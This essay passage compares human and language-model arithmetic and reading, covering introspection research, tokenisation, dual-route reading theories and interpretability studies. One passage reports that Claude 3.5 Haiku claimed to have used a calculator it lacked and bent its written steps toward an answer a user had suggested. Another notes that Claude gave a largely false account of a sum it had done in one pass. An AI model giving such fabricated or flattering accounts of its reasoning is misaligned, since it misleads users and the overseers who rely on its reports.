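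These experiments have weaknesses. Each correlation in the table rests on only five details, and a critic who reanalysed the data found evidence that the women did have some access to their own reasoning. Some individual explanations may have been true. If 10% of students name Tide without prompting and 20% do so with it, about half of the prompted students who said "Tide" would have said it anyway. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they accept that their results don't show that people could never be right.

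A larger problem with applying these experiments to addition is that they asked people what had influenced a choice, whereas someone who explains how she added 36 and 59 is describing a series of steps. She could be unable to say why she prefers one pair of stockings and still remember that she added the tens to get 80 before adding the ones to get 15.

### Unreliable reports about arithmetic

*Telling stories* (Kirk and Ashcraft, 2001) found that the instructions adults receive can change both the arithmetic strategies they report and how they perform. Because performance changed too, some people probably switched methods rather than just saying what the experimenter seemed to want. Their reports could then be accurate, but they would describe how people add under those instructions rather than how they usually add.

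The strategies people use can also vary with how they explain their answers. In *First- and second-order reactivity to verbal protocols*, 99 fourteen-year-olds answered six questions, and the 58 who explained their answers in writing used a different mix of strategies from the 41 who explained them aloud. *Individual strategy ratings improve the control for task difficulty effects* cites evidence that having to report affects speed and accuracy more in people with weak arithmetic skills than in people with stronger skills.

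The closest human parallel to Claude comes from children. In *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries* (Siegler and Stern, 1998), second graders solved problems of the form A + B − B over eight sessions. A child can solve 18 + 24 − 24 by adding 24 and then subtracting it, or by noticing that the 24s cancel and answering 18. The shortcut is much faster, so the researchers could detect it from a child's solution time. They also recorded how the child claimed to have solved each problem.

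Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut before they reported using it. Among children who got suitable problems on every trial, 80% reported it within five trials of the first time their speed revealed it. They could describe the shortcut a few problems later, so a lack of words can't explain why they were unable to report it at first.

The children's reports show that a person's account of a calculation does not always match the calculation. But the children are not just like Claude, because their reports came to match their methods after a little practice, and nobody has shown anything similar in Claude.

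### When people can report accurately

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied to Nisbett and Wilson with a theory of which reports to trust. They argued that people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. If an experimenter asks about something they never attended to, people have to infer an answer.

In one of their examples, an adult adds 3 and 4 by looking up the answer in memory, so she may be aware of the 3, the 4 and the 7 but has no intermediate steps to report. In another, she multiplies 17 by 45. She may at various points attend to the 3 she carries while multiplying 45 by 7, to the result, 315, and to the final 765, and she could report any of these.

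The theory implies that practice makes people worse at describing what they do, so a novice may be able to describe steps that an expert can't. Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a compiled computer program, which has been translated in advance into a form the machine can run directly. The compiled program runs much faster, but its intermediate results can no longer be inspected.

The experimenter's question also matters. People who think aloud during a task, or who describe a particular problem straight after solving it, can draw on what is still in memory. People who are asked afterwards how they solved a long series of problems have to generalise, and Ericsson and Simon warn that they may then describe how one *ought* to do the task. Details are also more convincing than agreement, because someone who answers "yes" when asked whether she used an intermediate result may be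 guessing. If she volunteers the right result, she probably had it in mind.

In 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but less than a third mentioned his hint when he asked how they had got the idea. Nisbett and Wilson consider this evidence that people don't know what prompts their ideas. Ericsson and Simon disagree, pointing out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did report the hint. Those who didn't report it said the solution had come to them all at once, so they may have had no intermediate steps to remember.

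This theory predicts that people adding 36 and 59 should be able to report that they got 80 and then 15, since each step takes about a second and they have to remember the results. They should be much less able to say how they got 15 from 6 and 9. The theory doesn't imply that self-reports are accurate in general. The children's shortcut is also harder for it to explain, because they had only just discovered the shortcut and so couldn't have automated it through practice.

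### How well strategy reports hold up

People's reports of how they do arithmetic have mostly agreed with other evidence when researchers checked them. In *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, 106 Dutch children solved simple multiplication problems and then said how they had done it. Their reports largely fitted the known patterns of speed, accuracy and errors for each strategy. *Standardized Assessment of Strategy Use and Working Memory* (2008) compared what 59 children said about simple additions with what observers recorded. Agreement was almost perfect, at 0.948 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. But observers can detect finger counting more easily than silent methods, so this result may not apply as well to adults.

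Adults' reports of their strategies also change in ways that make sense. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes experiments in which people checked sums such as 7 + 4 = 12. When they had to do a second task or repeat words aloud, fewer said they had counted and more said they had recalled the answer. It is hard to count silently while talking, so they had good reason to switch, and the switch helped the researchers explain their performance. For longer sums, eye movements have matched the strategies people reported.

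In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, two judges sorted children's descriptions of their methods into categories such as the school procedure, which starts with the units, and methods that start with the tens. The judges agreed on 97% of the problems, which shows that the descriptions were clear but not that they were true.

Some critics regard self-reports as little better than opinions, and psychologists have looked for a more objective measure. In 2007 Thevenot and colleagues tested people's memory for the numbers in a sum just after they had solved it, reasoning that a long calculation would weaken that memory more than recalling the answer would. Metcalfe (2010), in *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, found that switching from arithmetic to a memory task distorted the results. The test also failed to detect at least one factor known to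 affect people's choice of strategy. Because of these problems, it was not an improvement on self-reports.

### Where Claude and people differ

A person who says she carried a 1 may really have carried it. Schools teach children to perform column addition as well as describe it, so they can learn the method and the explanation from the same lesson. Some of the students in Brussels described carrying for every sum, and we have no particular reason to doubt them. Claude learned to describe column addition, but this did not lead it to use column addition inside a forward pass.

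People can also pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson proposed. An outsider who knew only that a Brussels student had added two numbers could do no better than guess the most common strategy, and would be right about 35% of the time. If students' reports match independent evidence much more often than that, they must contain information that the outsider lacks. By contrast, an outsider could have supplied everything in Claude's explanation.

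The fairest human comparison for a single forward pass may be adding 3 and 4, where a person also has no intermediate steps to report. A person asked how she got 7 might well say she just knew it, whereas Claude described three specific steps. Even "I just knew" could be wrong if Thevenot and her colleagues are right about rapid counting, and that dispute shows how little we can learn about such quick processes from people's reports.

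Claude's reports about itself also vary in how closely they depend on what happens inside it. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude says it has no record of him. Anthropic's researchers found that features for familiar names and known answers normally suppress this kind of reply. When they activated those features, Claude named an apparently random sport instead. Its statement that it doesn't know therefore depends on an internal signal of what it recognises. The signal can mislead, as when Claude recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and credited him with a well-known paper he didn't write. People have a comparable, and also fallible, sense of how far to trust their memories.

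Writing out the steps gives a model a better chance of describing them correctly, because it computes each new token partly from the steps it has already written. The same researchers examined three cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its steps. When it needed the square root of 0.64, its circuits computed the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one and seems to have guessed. In the third case, a user had suggested an answer to a problem with the same cosine, and Claude adjusted its steps to reach that answer.

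These three examples show that a model's written reasoning can be inaccurate even when the model writes it during the task. They all come from one old model, so they don't show how often this happens. Ericsson and Simon's defence of thinking aloud depends on people voicing what is already in their short-term memory, but a model can write a step that corresponds to nothing it has computed.

People also misdescribe their own thinking, so a model's false account of its computation does not show that it has an alien mind. There is still a narrower difference, because people can often accurately describe how they did a slow sum with several steps, whereas Claude gave a detailed and largely false account of a sum it had done in one pass. Anthropic notes that there are limits to what we can learn about a model just by talking to it.

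### How self-reports support the textbook baseline

Claude's explanation is probably a fair sample of how people write about addition, so it gives misleading support to the textbook baseline. A writer who wonders how people add may remember the procedure from school, find it in other people's explanations, and then get it again from Claude. These three sources may not be independent evidence, because all of them could be repeating the same school lesson.

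People don't always describe their sums this way. The students in Brussels, who named each result as they went, described column addition for only about one sum in seven, and participants in *Give or Take* said they had recalled the answers to 63% of additions. This may be because they were describing particular sums, whereas someone who imagines how "we" add is answering a general question. Ericsson and Simon expected people to answer that kind of question by describing the approved method.

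Researchers could test this by asking one group of adults how they usually add two-digit numbers and asking another group to explain how they solved each sum right after finishing it. If the first group mentioned carrying much more often, the textbook baseline would reflect people's general descriptions of arithmetic more than the methods they actually use.

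## Reading: letters, whole words and tokens

Many schools teach children to read by sounding words out. A child reading "mint" says a sound for each letter, from left to right, and blends the sounds into a word. Adults can easily mistake this procedure for the way they read now, because they remember learning it, as they remember learning column addition. Language models don't read this way, because they take in text as tokens.

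The contrast drew attention in August 2024, when people joked online that AI couldn't spell "strawberry". Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* reproduces a conversation in which a user spells out the word and ChatGPT still says it contains two r's. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) explain such failures by contrasting people, who learn letters in primary school as the basic element of language, with models, which "do not have the concept of a letter". According to the LessWrong post *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, a person can look at each of the ten letters and count the r's, but GPT-4o receives the word as a single token, number 101830.

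The post treats arithmetic the same way. In its account, a person can look at each digit, add the digits one at a time and carry, and small models that receive one digit per token can now do maths "the same way we do". This again uses the textbook procedure as the baseline for people, and the claim is doubtful for models too. Qwen3-4B receives its digits one at a time, yet it seems to estimate its carries.

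Both accounts are right that tokens make it hard to count letters, but counting letters is a different task from reading. Conde and colleagues also go too far in calling letters the basic element of language, since children learn to talk years before they learn to spell. A comparison between human reading and tokens has to start from how skilled readers use letters to recognize words.

### Mint, pint and slint

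The best-known theory is the dual-route model. *Dual route and connectionist models of reading* (Coltheart, 2006) describes how the model converts a printed word into a spoken one.

1. The reader identifies the letters.
2. On the whole-word route, the letters activate a matching entry in a mental store of spellings. That entry activates the word's stored pronunciation, either directly or through its meaning.
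3. On the letter-to-sound route, the reader divides the word into graphemes, the letters or groups of letters that stand for one sound, and converts them into sounds by rule, from left to right. "Sheep" has five letters but three graphemes: sh, ee and p.

The two routes work in parallel, and they don't always agree.

| Word | Whole-word route | Letter-to-sound route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| mint | Correct pronunciation | Correct pronunciation | Correct and fast |
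| pint | Correct pronunciation | Rhymes with "mint" | Correct but slower |
| slint | No entry | Rhymes with "mint" | A sensible pronunciation |

In the model's whole-word route, each letter activates every word in the store that has that letter in the same position. A c in first place, an a in second and a t in third together single out "cat". The route can't work by searching the store one entry at a time, because a skilled reader may know 20,000 printed words but takes only about 0.6 seconds to decide that "biddle" isn't one of them. That would leave 0.03 milliseconds per entry.

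*DRC* (2001) presents a computer version of the theory. Many of the properties that make a word slow for people to read also slow the program. *List context effects in languages with opaque and transparent orthographies* points out that the model really has three routes, because the whole-word route can either pass through meaning or bypass it. The program leaves out the one through meaning.

Skilled readers still need the letter-to-sound route for words they have never seen. Coltheart's example is Marfa Ignatyevna, a character in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose name appears in chapter 14 and not again until chapter 37. Readers who don't know Russian names tend to work out a pronunciation and remember it, because people remember sounds better than strings of letters.

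### Evidence for two routes

People take longer to read irregular words such as "pint" aloud than regular ones. The delay is large when the first grapheme is irregular, as in "chef", smaller when the second is, as in "sown", and absent when the third is, as in "steak". In the model, this happens because the letter-to-sound route works from left to right. It gets "chef" wrong early enough to interfere, but by the time it reaches the "ea" in "steak", the whole-word route has already supplied the pronunciation.

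Another experiment found signs of left-to-right processing even when people weren't trying to read. People asked to name the ink colour of a printed word say "red" faster if the word is "rat", which shares its first sound with "red", than if it is "cot". "Bad", which shares its last sound with "red", also helps, but less than "rat".

Brain damage can affect the routes separately. People with surface dyslexia lose access to many familiar spellings, so they may read "yacht" to rhyme with "matched", but they can still read regular words and invented ones. People with phonological dyslexia can read familiar words but struggle with invented ones like "slint". Phonological dyslexia shows that irregular words aren't simply harder than invented ones, because damage that impaired the invented words should then impair the irregular ones too.

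Reading one letter at a time can be a disorder. In *The reading brain*, Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) describe a case that Joseph Jules Dejerine reported in the 1890s, of a person who could still write but could no longer read words as wholes and had to go letter by letter. Letter-by-letter reading is therefore a poor standard for skilled readers.

### One network instead of two routes

In 1989 Seidenberg and McClelland challenged the need for separate routes. They trained a neural network to turn spellings into pronunciations, without giving it any rules or a list of words. It learned to pronounce regular and irregular words, but it was much worse than skilled readers at invented ones. Supporters of the dual-route model could therefore argue that the network had learned only the whole-word route.

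In *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading*, Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996) traced the problem to how the first network represented letters and sounds. With representations that made the regularities of English easier to learn, a single network read irregular words, and it read invented words as well as skilled readers do. A later version took longer to settle on an answer for words that people read more slowly.

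In this account, the network pronounces every word using the same connections, which reflect all the words it has learned. It has no rule for "slint" and no entry for "pint". The shared connections explain why "mint" can be a little awkward to pronounce despite being regular. Most words that end in "-int" rhyme with it, but learning "pint" also shapes the connections used for "mint". A theory based only on whether a word obeys the rules would not account for this influence.

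Surface dyslexia was harder to reproduce. The damaged network matched patients' reading only to a limited extent, and Plaut and colleagues got a better match from a network that had learned to pronounce words with support from their meanings. They concluded that reading relies on both meaning and sound to varying degrees, with irregular words relying more on meaning. Their theory has more than one pathway, but no strict division between rules and exceptions.

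Coltheart, who helped develop the dual-route model, objects that such networks don't learn as children do. One was trained on each of 2,998 words 300 times. Another was trained on each word 1,900 times and still got 25 wrong. A network also tends to forget one set of words if it stops training on them while it learns another. These problems are serious for a theory of how children learn to read but less serious for a theory of skilled reading, and Coltheart admits that the dual-route model explains little about learning. His stronger objection is that the networks process all the letters at once, so they can't explain why "chef" causes more delay than "steak".

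Later models combine the two ideas. The Connectionist Dual Process model keeps a store of whole words but replaces the fixed letter-to-sound rules with a trained network (*Reading Aloud*). In 2019 *NDRA*, which proposed a rival single-route model, said this hybrid gave the best simulations at the time. Researchers still disagree about whether people have a separate store of word forms, and *Using Monte-Carlo simulation to test predictions about the time-course* treats this as a key difference between current models.

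Ghuman and colleagues find that both sides agree on the main point, that readers of English connect parts of words with sounds and also connect whole words with pronunciations and meanings. On both accounts, a skilled reader can recognise "mint" without sounding it out.

The single-network account would also bring human reading closer to language models in a general way, since they too learn by adjusting connections, with no list of rules or exceptions. But the networks in this debate learned to turn letters into sounds, which a text-only model never does.

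### Letters all at once

A skilled reader who recognises "mint" as a whole still uses its letters. According to *Letters in words are read simultaneously, not in left-to-right sequence*, people have to identify individual letters to read words in an alphabet. Some theories held that people identify the letters one after another, at 10 to 25 milliseconds per letter. To test this, the researchers flashed four-letter words on a screen between two rows of hash marks and asked people to choose between two alternatives. They found that people begin to take in all four letters at the same time.

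Ghuman and colleagues review research on the visual word form area, a region on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds more to words than to other images. Recordings from electrodes inside the brain suggest that activity there reflects parts of words for about the first 250 milliseconds after a word appears. After that, it also distinguishes between words with similar spellings.

When readers take in letters together, they are less certain of the letters' order. People find it harder to reject "gadren" as a word than "gatsen", since "gadren" contains all the letters of "garden". *The benefit of simultaneous versus sequential presentation of memoranda in working memory* reports that this effect is stronger for letters than for digits. That difference would be useful, because swapping the digits of 36 gives another valid number, whereas "gadren" is almost certainly a misspelling.

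Similar effects occur in ordinary reading. In *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, researchers changed the letters of a word that readers were about to look at. Swapping two letters slowed readers only slightly, while replacing letters slowed them more. Skilled readers are evidently more flexible about the order of letters than about their identity.

A popular internet meme exaggerates this flexibility. According to the meme, research at Cambridge University found that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last stay in place. Language researchers at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge hadn't heard of any such research. Their example "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery" follows the rule but is still hard to read.

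To measure how jumbled letters hinder reading, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tracked people's eyes as they read sentences in which some words had two neighbouring letters swapped. *Reading without spaces* gives a similar example: "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help". People in the study understood the sentences fairly well, but they looked at words for longer and went back more often. *Jumbled letters*, a blog post about the study, gives the reading speeds.

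| Position of the swapped letters | Words per minute | Slower than normal by |
|---|---|---|
| None swapped | 255 | – |
| Middle of the word | 227 | 11% |
| End | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning | 163 | 36% |

The results are consistent with readers taking in a word's letters together but giving extra weight to the first ones. If people recognised words only by their overall shape or general mix of letters, the position of the swap shouldn't matter this much.

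### From tokens to words

A tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, gives common strings of letters their own tokens and breaks up rarer words. Conde and colleagues report that GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens. "Measurement" is a single token, but "organizing" becomes "organ" and "izing". Small changes to a word can change its tokens. GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as one token after a space, as "str", "raw" and "berry" without the space, and as four tokens in capitals.

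A model that receives a rare word in pieces has to link the pieces as parts of one word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied how this happens, mainly in Llama 2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. They first tested whether the model's internal state differs between real words and invented ones. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens each and made invented words by shuffling the tokens while keeping typical beginnings and endings in place.

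A simple classifier compared the model's state at the last token of each word with the states for words in the classifier's training data. In the first layers it did little better than chance. The two groups separated between layers 2 and 6, and by layer 13 the classifier was right 89% of the time. At the second-to-last token of longer words it was right only 61% of the time, so the model's state reflected that a word was complete, not just that some of its tokens often appear together.

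This resembles the task of telling "riddle" from "biddle". Coltheart argued in 2006 that no network without a separate entry for each word could do this accurately in the way people do. Llama 2 contains much of the information required, and Kaplan and colleagues found a similar trend with more plausible invented words. But the classifier, not the model, made the decisions, and nobody compared its difficulties with people's. The classifier may also have relied on traces of the words' meanings. Coltheart rejected that explanation of human performance because some people with severe damage to their knowledge of meanings can still do the task.

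Next, the researchers took words that normally have a single token and split them into several, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". If the model puts the word back together, its state at "ts" should come to resemble the token for "cats". At around layer 15, the closest match to this state in the model's vocabulary was the original word more than 80% of the time.

The researchers used a different test for words that never have a token of their own. They took the model's state at the end of such a word and inserted it into a new prompt, in place of a word that the model had to repeat. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in up to 64% of cases. For about 23% of words, no layer's state worked, so the model's internal vocabulary seems to lack some words, or the test misses some that it has.

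The model appears to rebuild the word in two stages. In the first two layers, attention brings information from the earlier pieces to the last one. The MLPs then add a representation of the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues detected this representation for 85% of the words they examined, usually before the word became readable in the model's overall state. Both this process and the dual-route model's whole-word route use familiar combinations of pieces to retrieve stored information about a word.

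To test the effect of misspellings, the researchers swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a letter or added one. The state at the last token then matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time, half as often as when they split the word without changing any letters.

We can't compare this figure with the 11% slowdown in people, because one measures the model's internal state and the other measures reading speed. The model might also work out a misspelled word from its context without representing it in the way the test detects. But we have reason to expect misspellings to cause people and models different difficulties. "Probelm" has the same letters as "problem", nearly all in the same places, so a human reader still has most of the usual evidence. For a model, swapping two letters can replace one familiar token with several that have no obvious connection with it. The effect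 of a misspelling on a model should therefore depend on where the token boundaries fall, while for people it depends on whether the swap is at the beginning, middle or end of the word. Kaplan and colleagues mixed several kinds of misspelling, so testing this prediction would require giving people and models the same misspelled sentences.

### What models learn about spelling

Models can learn how tokens are spelled without receiving the letters. Their training text contains words spelled out letter by letter, words in capitals, common misspellings and computer code that splits words into pieces, all of which carry information about the letters in a token.

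Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o how many r's there were in each of 7,790 English words. It was wrong 15.3% of the time. Further training on a separate set of words with the correct counts reduced its errors to 0.7%. The same training cut errors for the letter m from 11.8% to 1.6%, although the model had practised only on r. Errors for the letter a fell only from 13.0% to 12.6%. The model had evidently learned something about counting letters in general, but not as much as a person would, since anyone who can count r's can count a's.

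One commenter on *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* suggests a fairer human comparison. A person who hears the word "strawberry" can't see its letters either, but can count the r's by remembering how to spell it. The commenter showed that GPT-3.5, an older model, also got the right answer when prompted to write the letters one per line and keep a running count, although its working wrongly marked the first r next to the a.

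However, a model can have information about a token's spelling without always being able to use it. In the post, ChatGPT couldn't reverse "riedenheit", an obscure string of letters that has its own token, and could spell it in response to one question but not another. The commenter who had tested GPT-3.5 on "strawberry" got it to reverse the string by giving it seven detailed steps, which included thinking of longer words that contained the string.

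These results come from old models, and spelling mistakes are poor evidence about current ones. Conde and colleagues noted that newer reasoning models could solve the problem. In early 2025, Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* reported that several systems gave the wrong positions for letters, while o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, got them nearly right. Writing out the letters gives a model a separate token for each one, much as pen and paper help a person to add. A better score therefore doesn't mean that the model can now identify letters directly from the original tokens.

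### Two routes for copying

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) took the title of their paper, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, from research on reading. A person has to copy random letters one at a time, but can copy a meaningful phrase several words at a time. The researchers asked whether language models also have two ways to copy text that appeared earlier in a prompt.

Each layer of a model has several attention heads that run in parallel. Researchers already knew about induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. To find heads that copy whole words, Feucht and colleagues wrote a string of random tokens that ended in a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", and then repeated the string. They took one head's output from just before the word's second appearance and inserted it into a prompt that hadn't contained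 the word. If this made the word's second token more likely, the head was probably carrying the whole word, since a head that copied only the next token would have made the first token more likely.

They found two largely separate groups. Token heads attend to the next token to copy, while concept heads attend to the end of the next word, where Kaplan and colleagues found that models assemble whole words. The researchers then disabled each group by replacing its activity with an average, and tested the model on lists of ten words, with the following results for Llama 2 7B.

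| Task | Concept heads disabled | Token heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Translating, or giving synonyms or antonyms | Much worse | Little change |
| Copying random tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

Llama 2 could still copy English words after losing either group of heads, because either one is enough. When the researchers disabled 32 token heads and asked it to copy a whole sentence, it began to paraphrase, writing "many times" where the original had "in many cases". Llama 3 8B rewrote a short piece of Python as different code that did the same thing.

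The concept heads also seem to represent meanings that aren't tied to one language. The researchers took the heads' output from a prompt that translated the Spanish word for "child" into Italian and inserted it into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then tended to write the Chinese word for "child".

The separation was less clear in the other models. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling the token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two groups of heads may be partly fused because Pythia trained on much less text. In OLMo 2 7B, disabling the concept heads made the model worse at copying random tokens. Even in Llama 2, the separation was weaker for single-token words, because copying the token is nearly the same as copying the word.

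### How far the analogy goes

Feucht and colleagues compare the paraphrasing to deep dyslexia. They describe a patient who read CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school" after a brain injury. In their analogy, tokens correspond to graphemes, and a model without token heads shows "symptoms" (their quotation marks) like the patient's. They draw the analogy in their introduction but don't mention dyslexia in their conclusion, where they claim only that models have a second route for copying meaningful text. They tested no people, and their claim about copying doesn't depend on the analogy.

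The comparison with deep dyslexia is loose. In the dual-route model, losing only the letter-to-sound route causes phonological dyslexia, in which people still read familiar words correctly. Llama 2's results on word lists look more like phonological dyslexia, because without token heads the model could copy English words but not random tokens. The errors typical of deep dyslexia, such as reading "parrot" for CANARY, require further damage. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) also lists symptoms that Feucht and colleagues didn't look for, such as confusing words that look alike and reading concrete words better than abstract ones.

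A more basic difference is that copying has no equivalent of "pint", a word for which the two reading routes give different pronunciations. A reader who relies on letter-to-sound rules will mispronounce some familiar words, and the conflict between the routes slows people down. A model that copies token by token gets every word right, however it is pronounced. Much of the evidence for two routes in people comes from such conflicts, which don't arise when a model copies English words.

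Language models and human readers still divide the work in a similar way. In both, one route handles pieces and works for unfamiliar strings, while the other handles whole words, but only familiar ones. Either route can fail while the other keeps working. Evidence from interventions in models and from brain damage in people supports this similarity of method, but only at this coarse level. The steps within each route differ, and "grapheme" and "dyslexia" are labels borrowed from human reading when applied to models, because tokens don't stand for sounds.

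Kaplan's results support a similar conclusion about recognising words. Both people and models combine pieces into familiar words, and neither has to sound out a common word. As with addition, the gap shrinks if we compare models with skilled readers instead of with the beginner's procedure. It shrinks less than it does for addition because most of the students in Brussels gave up column addition, while skilled readers still identify the letters of every word they read and convert letters to sounds when a word is new.

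A model trained only on text has no route from print to speech. Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about how much this matters. One said that text doesn't contain the information needed for rhyme, since nothing in the spelling shows that "read" may not rhyme with "bead". Another replied that even English spelling reflects pronunciation to a considerable degree. A model can probably learn many facts about pronunciation from text, such as that "pint" doesn't rhyme with "mint", but learning these facts is different from producing the sounds. Models trained on speech could in principle develop something closer to the human route.

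A person and a model can both recognise an unfamiliar name such as Marfa Ignatyevna when it returns, but they do so differently. A person reading the novel remembers how the name sounds, because its spelling is hard to keep in mind for 23 chapters. A model that has the earlier chapters in its prompt can do this without a pronunciation, because it can attend directly to the earlier tokens of the name.

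People also have access to the letters themselves, so someone who has never seen "riedenheit" can reverse it by reading the letters from right to left. Readers move their eyes three to five times a second, according to Ghuman and colleagues, and can return to a word that puzzles them. A model has to rely on what it learned about each token in training, unless it writes the word out letter by letter or uses a tool that splits it into letters. One commenter thought that such tools could become as natural as moving one's eyes.
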